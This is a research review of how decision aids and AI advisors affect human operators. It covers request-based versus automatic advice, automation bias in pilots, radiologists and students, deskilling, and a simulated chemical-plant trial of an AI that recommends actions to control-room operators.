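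Even the contrast between one sketcher and four pilots in the automatic group could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a probability of about 0.3 for a gap at least that large if the versions made no difference. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same pilots, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route change, but the difference was only three pilots.

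The difference in exploration between the automatic and request groups in Case 3, nine against three, is harder to explain by chance, since the same test gives a probability of about 0.02. But Layton and colleagues compared the groups on many measures across four cases, so one or two such differences would be unsurprising even if the versions had the same effect.

The evidence on how computed routes change people's thinking is better, because the pilots' recorded comments fit their choices. In Case 1, nine in ten pilots took the computer's route whether or not they had asked for it, and hardly any of them considered that the forecast could be wrong. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people also followed wrong advice about as often when they requested it as when it appeared automatically.

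*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Their job is closer to a control-room operator's. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both experiments, with 57 people in all. It concludes that a recommendation can significantly affect how people assess a situation and compare the alternatives when it comes early in their own evaluation of the problem.

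"Early" is the important word there, and an ask-only design doesn't prevent early advice. In Case 3, one pilot in the request group looked only briefly at the weather before asking the computer for a route. On the grid, an operator who asks for a switching plan ten seconds after a line trips has done no more thinking than one who receives the plan unasked. Critiquing delays the computer's input more reliably, because the operator has to begin a plan first.

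An alert without a recommendation would do so too, and the sketching version gives some idea of how that might work. Pilots using it were told they had a decision to make, had to find their own route, and could have the computer calculate the consequences. They wasted more fuel in Case 2 and thought harder about the forecast in Case 1. The two are only loosely similar, because a human experimenter raised the problem, and Layton and colleagues never tested a version in which the computer only warned of a storm.

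They suggested a different remedy, in which the computer would show its best route on each side of the storm so that the pilot had to compare them. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

### Marks on a mammogram

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can use software that marks suspicious areas. Traditionally, the marks appear after radiologists have finished reading, to help catch anything they missed. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared these automatic prompts with a system that hid each mark until the reader clicked on its location.

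Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 sets of images twice, once with each system. Eighty of the sets contained a cancer, including 17 that the original screening had missed. In the session with prompts, readers recorded their findings before and after the marks appeared, which also measured how well they did unaided.

The researchers calculated accuracy from the scores that readers gave to suspicious spots. A clinic that recalled only women with very high scores would find few cancers but alarm few healthy women, while a lower cut-off would find more cancers and alarm more healthy women. For every possible cut-off, the researchers plotted the share of cancers that the reader had correctly located against the share of women without cancer whom the reader would have recalled. They used only the part of the curve where at most 20 per cent of women without cancer would be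 recalled, because screening programmes operate in that range. The reported figure amounts to the average height of that part of the curve, so 0.57 means that readers correctly located about 57 per cent of cancers, averaged over those cut-offs.

Unaided readers scored 0.57. With queries they scored 0.62, equivalent to about four more of the 80 cancers. Automatic prompts made no difference.

Mammogram readers may miss a cancer because they never look at the spot, or because they look and judge it harmless. Asking the software about a spot can help only with the second kind of error, because a reader who hasn't noticed the spot has no reason to click on it. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier research which found that misjudgement was the more common cause, and that readers dismissed many cancers even after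 the software had marked them. If so, a second opinion on a spot that already worries the reader addresses the usual problem, which a prompt that only marks the spot does not.

However, the requested and automatic advice also differed in content and timing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were plain outlines, while a queried mark came with the software's score for how suspicious it was. Queries brought up marks during the reading, while prompts appeared at the end. Scored prompts, or prompts during the reading, might also have helped. The reported P value of 0.009 doesn't rule this out, because it comes from comparing queries with unaided reading, not with prompts.

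Hupse and colleagues thought false alarms partly explained the result. Readers clicked on only a few areas, so they saw fewer wrong marks, and none appeared in unexpected places to distract them. Health Imaging reported that the benefit varied widely among the 12 readers and was smaller or absent for the more experienced ones, who were more accurate unaided.

In the 2010 experiment, readers using the query system did not see many of the software's marks. Nine people, four of them radiologists, read 120 cases with and without queries, including 40 with cancers that the original screeners had missed. The software had marked 587 areas, only 41 of them correctly. The average reader never clicked on 274 of the 546 false marks (half), and neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 true marks (12 per cent).

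Readers' queries thus filtered the software's marks. About 11 per cent of the marks that readers uncovered were correct, compared with 7 per cent of all the marks the system could have shown. But readers queried only what they already found suspicious, so they did not see five correct marks on cancers they had passed over.

The readers correctly located 34.8 per cent of the cancers with queries and 25.1 per cent without them, at cut-offs that would recall fewer than 10 per cent of women without cancer. They took about 85 seconds a case either way. Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, who went from 25.2 to 39.2 per cent. The radiologists went from 24.9 to 29.3 per cent, and one of them did worse. This experiment had no group with automatic prompts, so it supports queries only in comparison with no help.

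Samulski and colleagues also tried combining the readers' and the software's scores automatically, with no clicking required. For each spot a reader had reported, they took a weighted average of the two scores, counting the software's as zero if it hadn't marked the spot. This raised the readers' average to 32.9 per cent, not significantly different from the result with queries. For the four radiologists it gave 32.7 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent when they weighed the software's scores themselves. With only four people the difference could be chance, but it suggests that experts who request a second opinion may not give it enough weight.

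A control-room assistant could use the same method. An operator might click on a transmission line to see its forecast load and the estimated likelihood of an overload. Clicking is quicker than typing, and the operator doesn't have to work out how to word a question. But a radiologist examines every image, while FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 wouldn't have clicked on a line they believed was healthy.

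The flight and mammography results conflict less than they seem to, because the automatic advice came at different points in the decision. The pilots received it before they had begun to think, and it shaped what came next, while the radiologists saw their prompts after they had made up their minds and changed very little. This difference in timing may matter more than whether the person or the system started the exchange.

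### How clients judge an expert who calls on an AI

Whether the expert calls on the AI could also affect other people's trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human advisor. The advisor worked alone, chose to consult an AI, or had an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged mistakes by itself. The advisor either made no mistake or failed to notice that a student had picked an invalid course. The final schedule was always correct.

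Their paper calls the AI "proactive" when the advisor invokes it and "reactive" when it monitors automatically, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Anyone who quotes the results by label alone is likely to get them backwards.

Mistakes reduced trust in the advisor on every measure and made people less willing to use the same advisor again. People did not trust the AI more for catching them. Trust in the advisor, the AI and the two as a team did not differ significantly depending on whether the advisor had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in automatically.

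A result like this can simply mean that an experiment was too small, so Kim and colleagues also calculated how strongly the data favoured no effect over an effect. The factor was about four to seven, which is moderate evidence. They had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the advisor's mistakes and the type of AI support, and a lower chance in the comparisons that left out the advisor-only groups, so they can't exclude smaller effects. After mistakes, trust in the advisor fell most when there was no AI, less when the advisor invoked one, and least when the AI monitored automatically, but these differences weren't statistically reliable.

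The participants were clients looking at a series of screenshots. They never used the AI themselves and could not check its advice, and the AI was right every time it intervened. Their answers therefore do not show how much an operator would trust an assistant, or whether that trust would match its reliability.

They are more relevant to people who depend on the operator. A field crew that receives a switching order usually can't check the whole plan, much as the students couldn't check the course rules. If crews react as the students did, they will judge the operator by the mistakes they see, including those the assistant catches in time. An operator who worries about looking incompetent might then prefer an assistant that corrects mistakes privately, before the order goes out.

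## What happens when the recommendation is wrong?

People with an automated aid usually do better than people without one when the aid is right, and worse when it is wrong. Experimenters have found this among pilots, air traffic controllers and students running simulated equipment. It is less clear whether an aid that describes a problem is safer than one that proposes an action, and whether trained crews in a realistic control room are as vulnerable to wrong advice as the people in most of these experiments.

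### From advice to error

In the example of the two transmission lines, the assistant recommends closing a switch, but its model of the grid doesn't include the crew repairing equipment behind that switch. The operator has several chances to catch the mistake and can miss each one in a different way.

| Step | How the operator can go wrong | Does it matter who started the exchange? |
|---|---|---|
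| Noticing | Stops scanning the grid because the assistant usually reports trouble | Yes. This is mainly a risk with a proactive assistant |
| Forming a first idea | Starts from the computer's plan instead of an independent view | Partly. Unrequested advice can arrive first, but an operator can also ask too early |
| Searching | Checks the line loads that the plan mentions, but not the repair schedule | Probably little |
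| Reading | Opens the repair schedule without taking in the entry about the switch | Probably little |
| Choosing | Sees the conflict but trusts the computer, or accepts the plan because it is ready and an alternative would take work | Probably little |

A failure at the first step produces an omission error, and failures at the later steps mostly produce commission errors.

"Probably little" is a judgement, because the main experiments on wrong advice used an aid that volunteered it. This judgement fits the rerouting experiment, in which pilots followed the computer about as often whether or not they had asked for a route.

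As in the flight and mammography studies, the timing of advice seems to matter. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two experiments on hurried decisions. Advice reduced the harm from time pressure only if it came after people had made their own assessment. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

### Missed events and false instructions

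Much of the research on automation bias goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flight task. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, so students with the computer could have caught every one of its mistakes.

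When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students with only the instruments responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about 65 per cent of cases. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were student volunteers using a basic simulator.

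Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Some pilots "remembered" cues that they had expected to see but that had never appeared. This is a problem for control-room accident investigators, because an operator may honestly report that a check found something it did not.

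Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The study therefore only weakly supports the idea that a supervisor can prevent automation bias by reminding operators who is responsible.

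A second person may not help much either. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to miss events the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong directives. Control rooms rely heavily on colleagues to catch mistakes, but two people who read the same recommendation aren't independent checks on it. The result might not apply to a colleague who works from different displays or joins the discussion later.

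In the same study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Operators can question a recommendation they receive, but a missing alert gives them no cue to start checking. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" misrepresent the causes of omission errors with alerting systems, and that training and new procedures don't address all of those causes. A grid operator with 41 readings to watch may sensibly leave one to the assistant, and telling that operator to be less trusting doesn't create time to watch them all.

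*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports what may be the closest of these experiments to control-room work. Experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They worked in a simulation of a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own headings, altitudes and speeds, making traffic harder to predict. Controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

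These controllers had the right training and a task much like a grid operator's, since both watch many changing quantities for signs that a limit will be violated. But a laboratory session packs into hours the failures that a working controller might see over years. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern in another conflict-detection task. Compared with manual work, participants gave more correct answers when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

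### Describing the problem or giving the instruction

If wrong advice is dangerous because people follow it, a designer could leave out the advice and display only the state of the system. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, call for partly opposite responses, so applying the remedy for one to the other can make things worse.

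In a study of how pilots handle icing, nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also told them what to do. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Wrong information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

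Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, such as process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a similar result from a simulated military command task, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid gave one specific recommendation.

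But a status display can also lead straight to the wrong action, as Manzey and colleagues found in their own work. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause, choose the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady by hand for the minute that the repair took. One group of 14 worked without help, and three other groups of 14 had different aids:

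- The diagnosis aid identified the fault.
- The recommending aid identified the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The implementing aid did both and carried out the actions once the student approved.

The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then got one wrong. Trainers had warned students that this could happen and told them to check every diagnosis. Even so, six of the 14 students with the diagnosis aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did seven with the recommending aid and five with the implementing aid. Only one of the 14 students working unaided got that fault wrong.

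The three aids didn't differ significantly, so leaving out the list of actions gave no visible protection. This seems to conflict with the icing result, but the icing task left more to decide after the diagnosis. In the spacecraft, each fault had its own repair order, so a student who accepted the diagnosis had in effect accepted the repair. The pilots with status displays still had to work out how to fly the aircraft, which gave them another chance to notice that something didn't fit.

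A control-room message can act as a diagnosis or an instruction, depending on how much choice it leaves the operator. A warning that a line will exceed its limit in 20 minutes leaves the operator to choose among several remedies. "Valve 12 has stuck open" leaves almost no choice, so an operator may treat it as an instruction even if the developer calls it a diagnosis. The spacecraft experiment also had small groups, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the diagnosis aid.

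### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

The usual explanation for commission errors is that people don't check. The spacecraft simulator could test this because it hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for only ten seconds. The logs therefore recorded which readings each student had opened.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on each reading once the evidence stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it had kept to their normal speed.

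Manzey and colleagues then tested 88 more students, all using the implementing aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student had to report what the readings had been. This time 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, six of whom had not opened every necessary reading. Of the five who had, four could not report the evidence correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

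Designs that rely on operators to verify advice may fail if checking becomes a habit. Suppose a grid assistant requires the operator to open the repair schedule before accepting a switching plan. The log would show a completed check, even if the operator opened the schedule expecting to find nothing wrong. It would be harder to check out of habit if the assistant asked a question that the operator can't answer without reading the schedule, such as which crews are working behind the switch.

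Seeing the aid fail worked better than warnings. Half of the 88 students had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. After the early failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust in the aid. Even then, they kept checking more thoroughly, which a questionnaire about trust would have missed.

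Simulator training could use this effect by including unannounced wrong recommendations. Control-room operators already train on simulators, so this would require few extra resources. The students' session lasted at most two hours, so it is unknown whether the effect would persist through months of reliable service.

### When does the help outweigh the harm?

The aids were useful despite these errors. With correct advice, students in the first spacecraft experiment got nearly every diagnosis right, compared with 91 per cent for the unaided group. They also worked faster and reported a lower workload.

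A rough calculation shows how reliable such an aid has to be. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the advice is right, *l* the loss when it is wrong, and *r* the share of cases in which it is right. The aid reduces the total number of errors if *rg* is greater than (1 − *r*)*l*, which means that:

*r* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

Here the gain from a correct recommendation, *g*, is about 9 percentage points. The loss from a wrong one is about 36 points, because 93 per cent of unaided students diagnosed the difficult fault correctly, compared with only 57 per cent of students with an aid. An aid must therefore be right more than 36/45, or 80 per cent, of the time to prevent more errors than it causes. The aids were right in 18 cases out of 19, about 95 per cent, so on balance they prevented errors.

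That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors caused by wrong advice do five times as much harm as the ones that right advice prevents, the threshold rises to 180/189, or about 95 per cent, and the aids prevent only about as much harm as they cause. In a control room, wrong advice may be most common in unfamiliar situations, where mistakes do the most harm. But people who have seen several failures check more carefully, which lowers *l*. The calculation can help a buyer think about whether to purchase an aid, but it is not a safety standard.

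### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers use "degree of automation" for how much of the job an aid takes over. It is higher for an aid that recommends an action than for one that only gives a diagnosis, and higher still for one that also carries out the action. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend what they call the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The effect is that a higher degree of automation helps more in routine operation, but performance suffers more when the automation fails.

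Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the aids by degree of automation and then ranked the results. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher result and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. The averages were:

| Measure | Average tau |
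|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Performance after losing the aid | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

With more automation, operators therefore tended to do routine work better and have a lighter workload, but they also tended to have poorer awareness and perform worse once the aid was gone. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. For that comparison, the average for performance after losing the aid was −0.90. The researchers concluded that operators who may have to take over should stay involved in choosing actions.

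This figure has had a lot of influence given how little evidence supports it. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after people lost the aid, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. One was the spacecraft experiment, in which students with the recommending aid coped with its removal about as well as those with the diagnosis aid. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions fell behind. This is fairly reassuring for an assistant that only advises.

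An operator knows when the assistant has gone blank but may not notice when it confidently recommends a wrong plan. The meta-analysis counted errors such as following bad advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so the case against aids that make recommendations rests more on individual experiments, such as the one with the icing displays, than on the −0.90.

An earlier study with much the same spacecraft task doesn't fit this pattern. Some participants had an aid that would act unless they vetoed it, while others had one that only recommended actions. The first group checked the aid's diagnoses for longer and coped better when it failed. They had a fixed time in which to veto, so they gained nothing by approving quickly. The way people accept a recommendation can affect how much they check it as much as the recommendation itself does.

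### The test with nuclear operators

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a simulator that reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system.

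Situation awareness rose with more automation, though it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. Their most important objection is that the procedure system itself never failed. The failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, and the system went on giving correct support. An aid that works properly could well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also raised these objections:

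- The measure of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important, not what their values were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.
- The operators themselves reported more of the problems associated with being "out of the loop" as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

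The objection about sample size is serious because a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate loss of performance. If each crew works under two conditions, the difference must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative and suspected the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In many accidents, the automation works as designed but receives false data from a sensor, or has a mode that operators don't understand. The grid assistant, whose model leaves out the repair crew, fails in this way.

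Several things could explain why licensed crews didn't show the pattern. They know the plant well enough to judge a procedure against it, they have colleagues and independent alarms, and they train for failures. A procedure system also handles steps they already know. But the aid never gave bad advice, which could also explain the result, so the experiment can't show whether any of these things made the crews less vulnerable.

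The experiment gives control-room designers useful evidence that good computer support needn't make a crew less aware of the plant, but no evidence on whether the same crew would catch a wrong recommendation. Experiments on that question have used mostly students and pilots. Testing licensed operators in a full-scope simulator that occasionally gives them bad advice would settle more than another exchange of replies.

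### Losing the skill to work without advice

Wrong advice is more dangerous if the operator can no longer produce a better answer. Bainbridge explained in 1983 that people keep skills by using them and seeing the results, so an experienced operator who spends years watching automatic equipment may become an inexperienced one. When the equipment fails, the operator has to take over with rusty skills in a situation that is probably harder than normal.

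She also noted that the first generation of supervisors had learned the process by running it manually, an advantage their successors would lack. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would almost never practise on the real process. She proposed remedies such as a period of manual control in each shift and regular practice on simulators.

In the spacecraft experiment, a small loss of this kind appeared after about two hours. When every group worked without an aid in the last block, students whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse at stabilising the system than in the first block, while those whose aids had left the actions to them had improved. None of the three groups got worse at diagnosing faults, even though the aids had been giving them diagnoses. All of them had kept checking those diagnoses, which may have served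 as practice.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

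If the AI caused the drop, it did so quickly and in doctors with long experience. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 counting those done with AI, so tiredness or a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. The AI highlighted growths without being asked, and nobody tested a version that did so only on request.

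How much skill operators keep depends on which parts of the job they still do themselves. An ask-only assistant should preserve more skill if operators work on a problem before asking, but would preserve little if they ask at once every time. A proactive assistant that only warns of an overload still leaves them to practise finding the remedy.

The endoscopists were using a visual skill many times a day, and the AI took over part of that practice. Control-room operators seldom deal with real emergencies, so they already depend on simulators to practice for them. An assistant that helps only in emergencies therefore can't take away much experience on the job. The skills used in everyday decisions are more at risk. A grid operator who picks from a computer's list of switching plans every evening gets less practice at devising one, but will need that skill when none of the listed plans is safe.

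## What have trials of AI support in control rooms found?

People who get advice from a computer in a simulated control room usually act faster than people who don't. It is less certain that they keep the plant safer, and in the most thoroughly documented recent trial, the people with AI support seemed to understand less of what was happening. The participants in that trial were mostly students running a simulated chemical plant. The AI volunteered its recommendations, so the trial compared a proactive assistant with no assistant.

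### One experiment, four control rooms

Researchers from Turin, Dublin and Hagenberg in Austria built the AI and ran the trial. They have published a series of papers on it, all based on a single dataset of 92 people, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Experiment data*. Four of these papers reporting the same result therefore don't provide independent confirmation of it.

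Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering. A few were doctoral candidates or professors, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. They ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It had 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant, and three screens, one of which displayed the alarm list and whatever guidance the participant had. The researchers divided people into four groups:

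| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | On paper | None |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | None |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | None |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Volunteers recommendations |

A procedure here is a list of steps for dealing with one alarm. After about an hour of training, each person had 15 to 18 minutes for each of three faults, always in the same order:

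- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls and the tank could collapse inwards. The operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The nitrogen supply itself fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- A temperature control fails in a way that nobody can repair from the control room. The operator has to call the supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms sound.

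The comparison between groups 3 and 4 matters most because their screens were the same except for the AI. Any difference in their results is therefore probably due to the AI. The two groups had 47 or 48 people in total, depending on the paper.

### How the AI arrives at a recommendation

The AI has two parts. The main one is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links quantities such as nitrogen flow, pump power and tank pressure over time. The researchers built most of it from the physical equations of the plant, so an engineer can trace why it recommends a particular action. It works in four steps:

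1. It compares the readings with each other. If the automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is low, the readings conflict.
2. It looks for a fault that would explain the conflict, such as a failed control valve.
3. It projects the state of the tank for each of the next ten minutes under different actions.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected utility.

For the last step, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the same project, uses the same expected-utility rule as Horvitz's LookOut, but with any number of possible plant states instead of two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the second fault there is an 80 per cent chance that only the automatic control has failed and a 20 per cent chance that the nitrogen supply has failed. Setting the flow by hand causes no loss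 if the control is at fault, but a loss of 100 if the supply is. Switching to the backup causes a loss of 30 in both cases, because the pressure drops while the backup starts. The expected loss is 20 for setting the flow by hand and 30 for switching, so the AI recommends setting it by hand. If the flow stays low, the chance of a supply failure might rise to 95 per cent. The expected loss from setting the flow by hand would then be 95, and the AI would recommend the backup.

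The real system first assumes that the control has failed, checks again after ten seconds, and attributes the conflict to the supply if it persists. The system expresses utilities as monetary costs, and the researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars. Its advice therefore depends on these costs as well as the physics, and a company that undervalued a lost tank would get riskier recommendations.

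The influence diagram recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the first fault. A second program, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, then picks an exact figure, such as 5.6. If that figure is outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This keeps the second program, which is harder to inspect, from overriding the influence diagram. The check doesn't help if the influence diagram has identified the wrong fault, because the range will then be wrong too.

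The AI's recommendation appears in a box beside the procedures, sometimes before any alarm has sounded. It gives the likely cause and a short list of steps. The operator presses a button to acknowledge it, then carries out the steps. The button blinks whenever the recommendation changes. The full procedures remain available, so participants can follow the AI, the procedures or both.

The test favoured the AI in one respect, because the researchers built its models around the faults they planned to simulate. For the third fault, they modelled only what that fault required, because modelling the entire process was too much work. A working plant would also produce faults that nobody had modelled.

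### Faster action, but much the same outcome

| Measure | AI group compared with the group that had only on-screen procedures | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action and to the right setting | Shorter | For the first two faults, but not the third |
| What happened to the plant | Nearly the same | No visible difference |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | Slightly lower | No |
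| Frustration | Lower | Yes |
| Heart rate | Lower | Borderline |
| Awareness, as rated by participants (SART) | Slightly lower | No |
| Awareness, as scored by researchers (SPAM) | Lower | Yes |

The best-supported result is that the AI group was faster. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) also found that the group's settings were closer to those in the procedure manual, and that it faced fewer alarms and recovered from faults sooner.

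The researchers also recorded consequences for the plant, such as air getting into the tank, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and the groups were nearly equal on these. The AI group scored higher on "overall performance", but that score was based on recovery time, so it is largely another measure of speed. Saving a few minutes could still prevent an accident in a plant with a smaller safety margin.

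The evidence that the AI reduced workload is weaker than the papers' conclusions suggest. Of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings, only frustration differed significantly. The AI group had a lower average heart rate, but one test gave a P value of 0.05 and another 0.09. The analysis used data from only 31 people and did not adjust for each person's normal heart rate. Abbas and colleagues also found slightly higher skin conductance in the AI group, which usually indicates more arousal.

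The experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. With about 24 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations, which is large.

### Did people with the AI understand less?

Abbas and colleagues report in their results section that situation awareness was lower in the AI group. They write in the abstract that the AI increased it, but their statistical tests support the results section. The AI group did significantly worse when researchers questioned them during the task, although participants' ratings of their own awareness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

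One explanation is that people with the AI felt well informed while knowing less. But the two groups didn't answer the same questions. Amazu and colleagues list them:

| Question | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI's advice about? |
| Second | Why did the alarm go off, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
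| Third | What will change in the plant now that you have acted, and why? | The same |

The AI group was also questioned earlier. Most participants answered at around minutes 6, 8 and 12, but the AI group got its first question as early as minute 2, because the AI's suggestions came so early. That left the group less time to understand the plant before answering. The researchers scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5, and they must have known who had the AI, since they asked that group different questions.

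The third question gives the fairest comparison because everyone got the same wording. The AI group still scored significantly lower on it, so differences in wording on the other questions can't explain the whole gap, though the timing and the scoring might.

Eye-tracking data make a real loss of awareness more plausible. People with the AI looked mostly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer detailed plant diagrams. There is less reason to study the tank if the box gives the cause of a fault and the exact setting that will fix it. The researchers suspect over-reliance, and think that people who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

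Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite with licensed nuclear crews, whose awareness rose with more automation. The two experiments measured awareness differently, and the crews knew their plant far better than the students knew theirs. A skilled operator may follow a recommendation and still keep track of the plant, while a beginner has to choose between the two.

### How people used the advice

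Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) watched participants work and report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people in the AI group didn't notice the suggestion straight away. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others followed the AI but skipped crucial steps, so the fault remained.

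Some participants tried to follow the AI and the procedure together. The two gave largely the same guidance but in different forms, and participants sometimes thought they conflicted. When this happened, participants tended to give up on the AI.

Human advice worked no better during the flood of alarms that came with the third fault. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did. Simple display flaws also caused problems. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown by mistake while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

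Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues advise against showing the AI's suggestions immediately. They recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first, then choose whether to look at the suggestion. This is close to an ask-only design, although the assistant they tested was proactive.

Their observations only partly support this. Hiding the suggestion would help people who were confused by two sets of instructions at once, but not those who overlooked a visible box, since they would be even less likely to open a hidden one. Operators would also lose the warning that arrives before the alarm, which may be the AI's main advantage. The researchers haven't reported a test of the hidden version.

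Amazu and colleagues also found that adding the AI made no significant difference to how helpful participants rated the written procedures. For the first fault, the average rating was 4.23 out of 5 without the AI and 4.26 with it. For the third, it was 3.32 without and 3.10 with. Colouring alarms by priority, a much simpler change, raised the average rating from 2.81 to 4.38 for help in telling urgent alarms from minor ones. A plant that still displays all its alarms in one colour should probably add priority colours before buying an AI.

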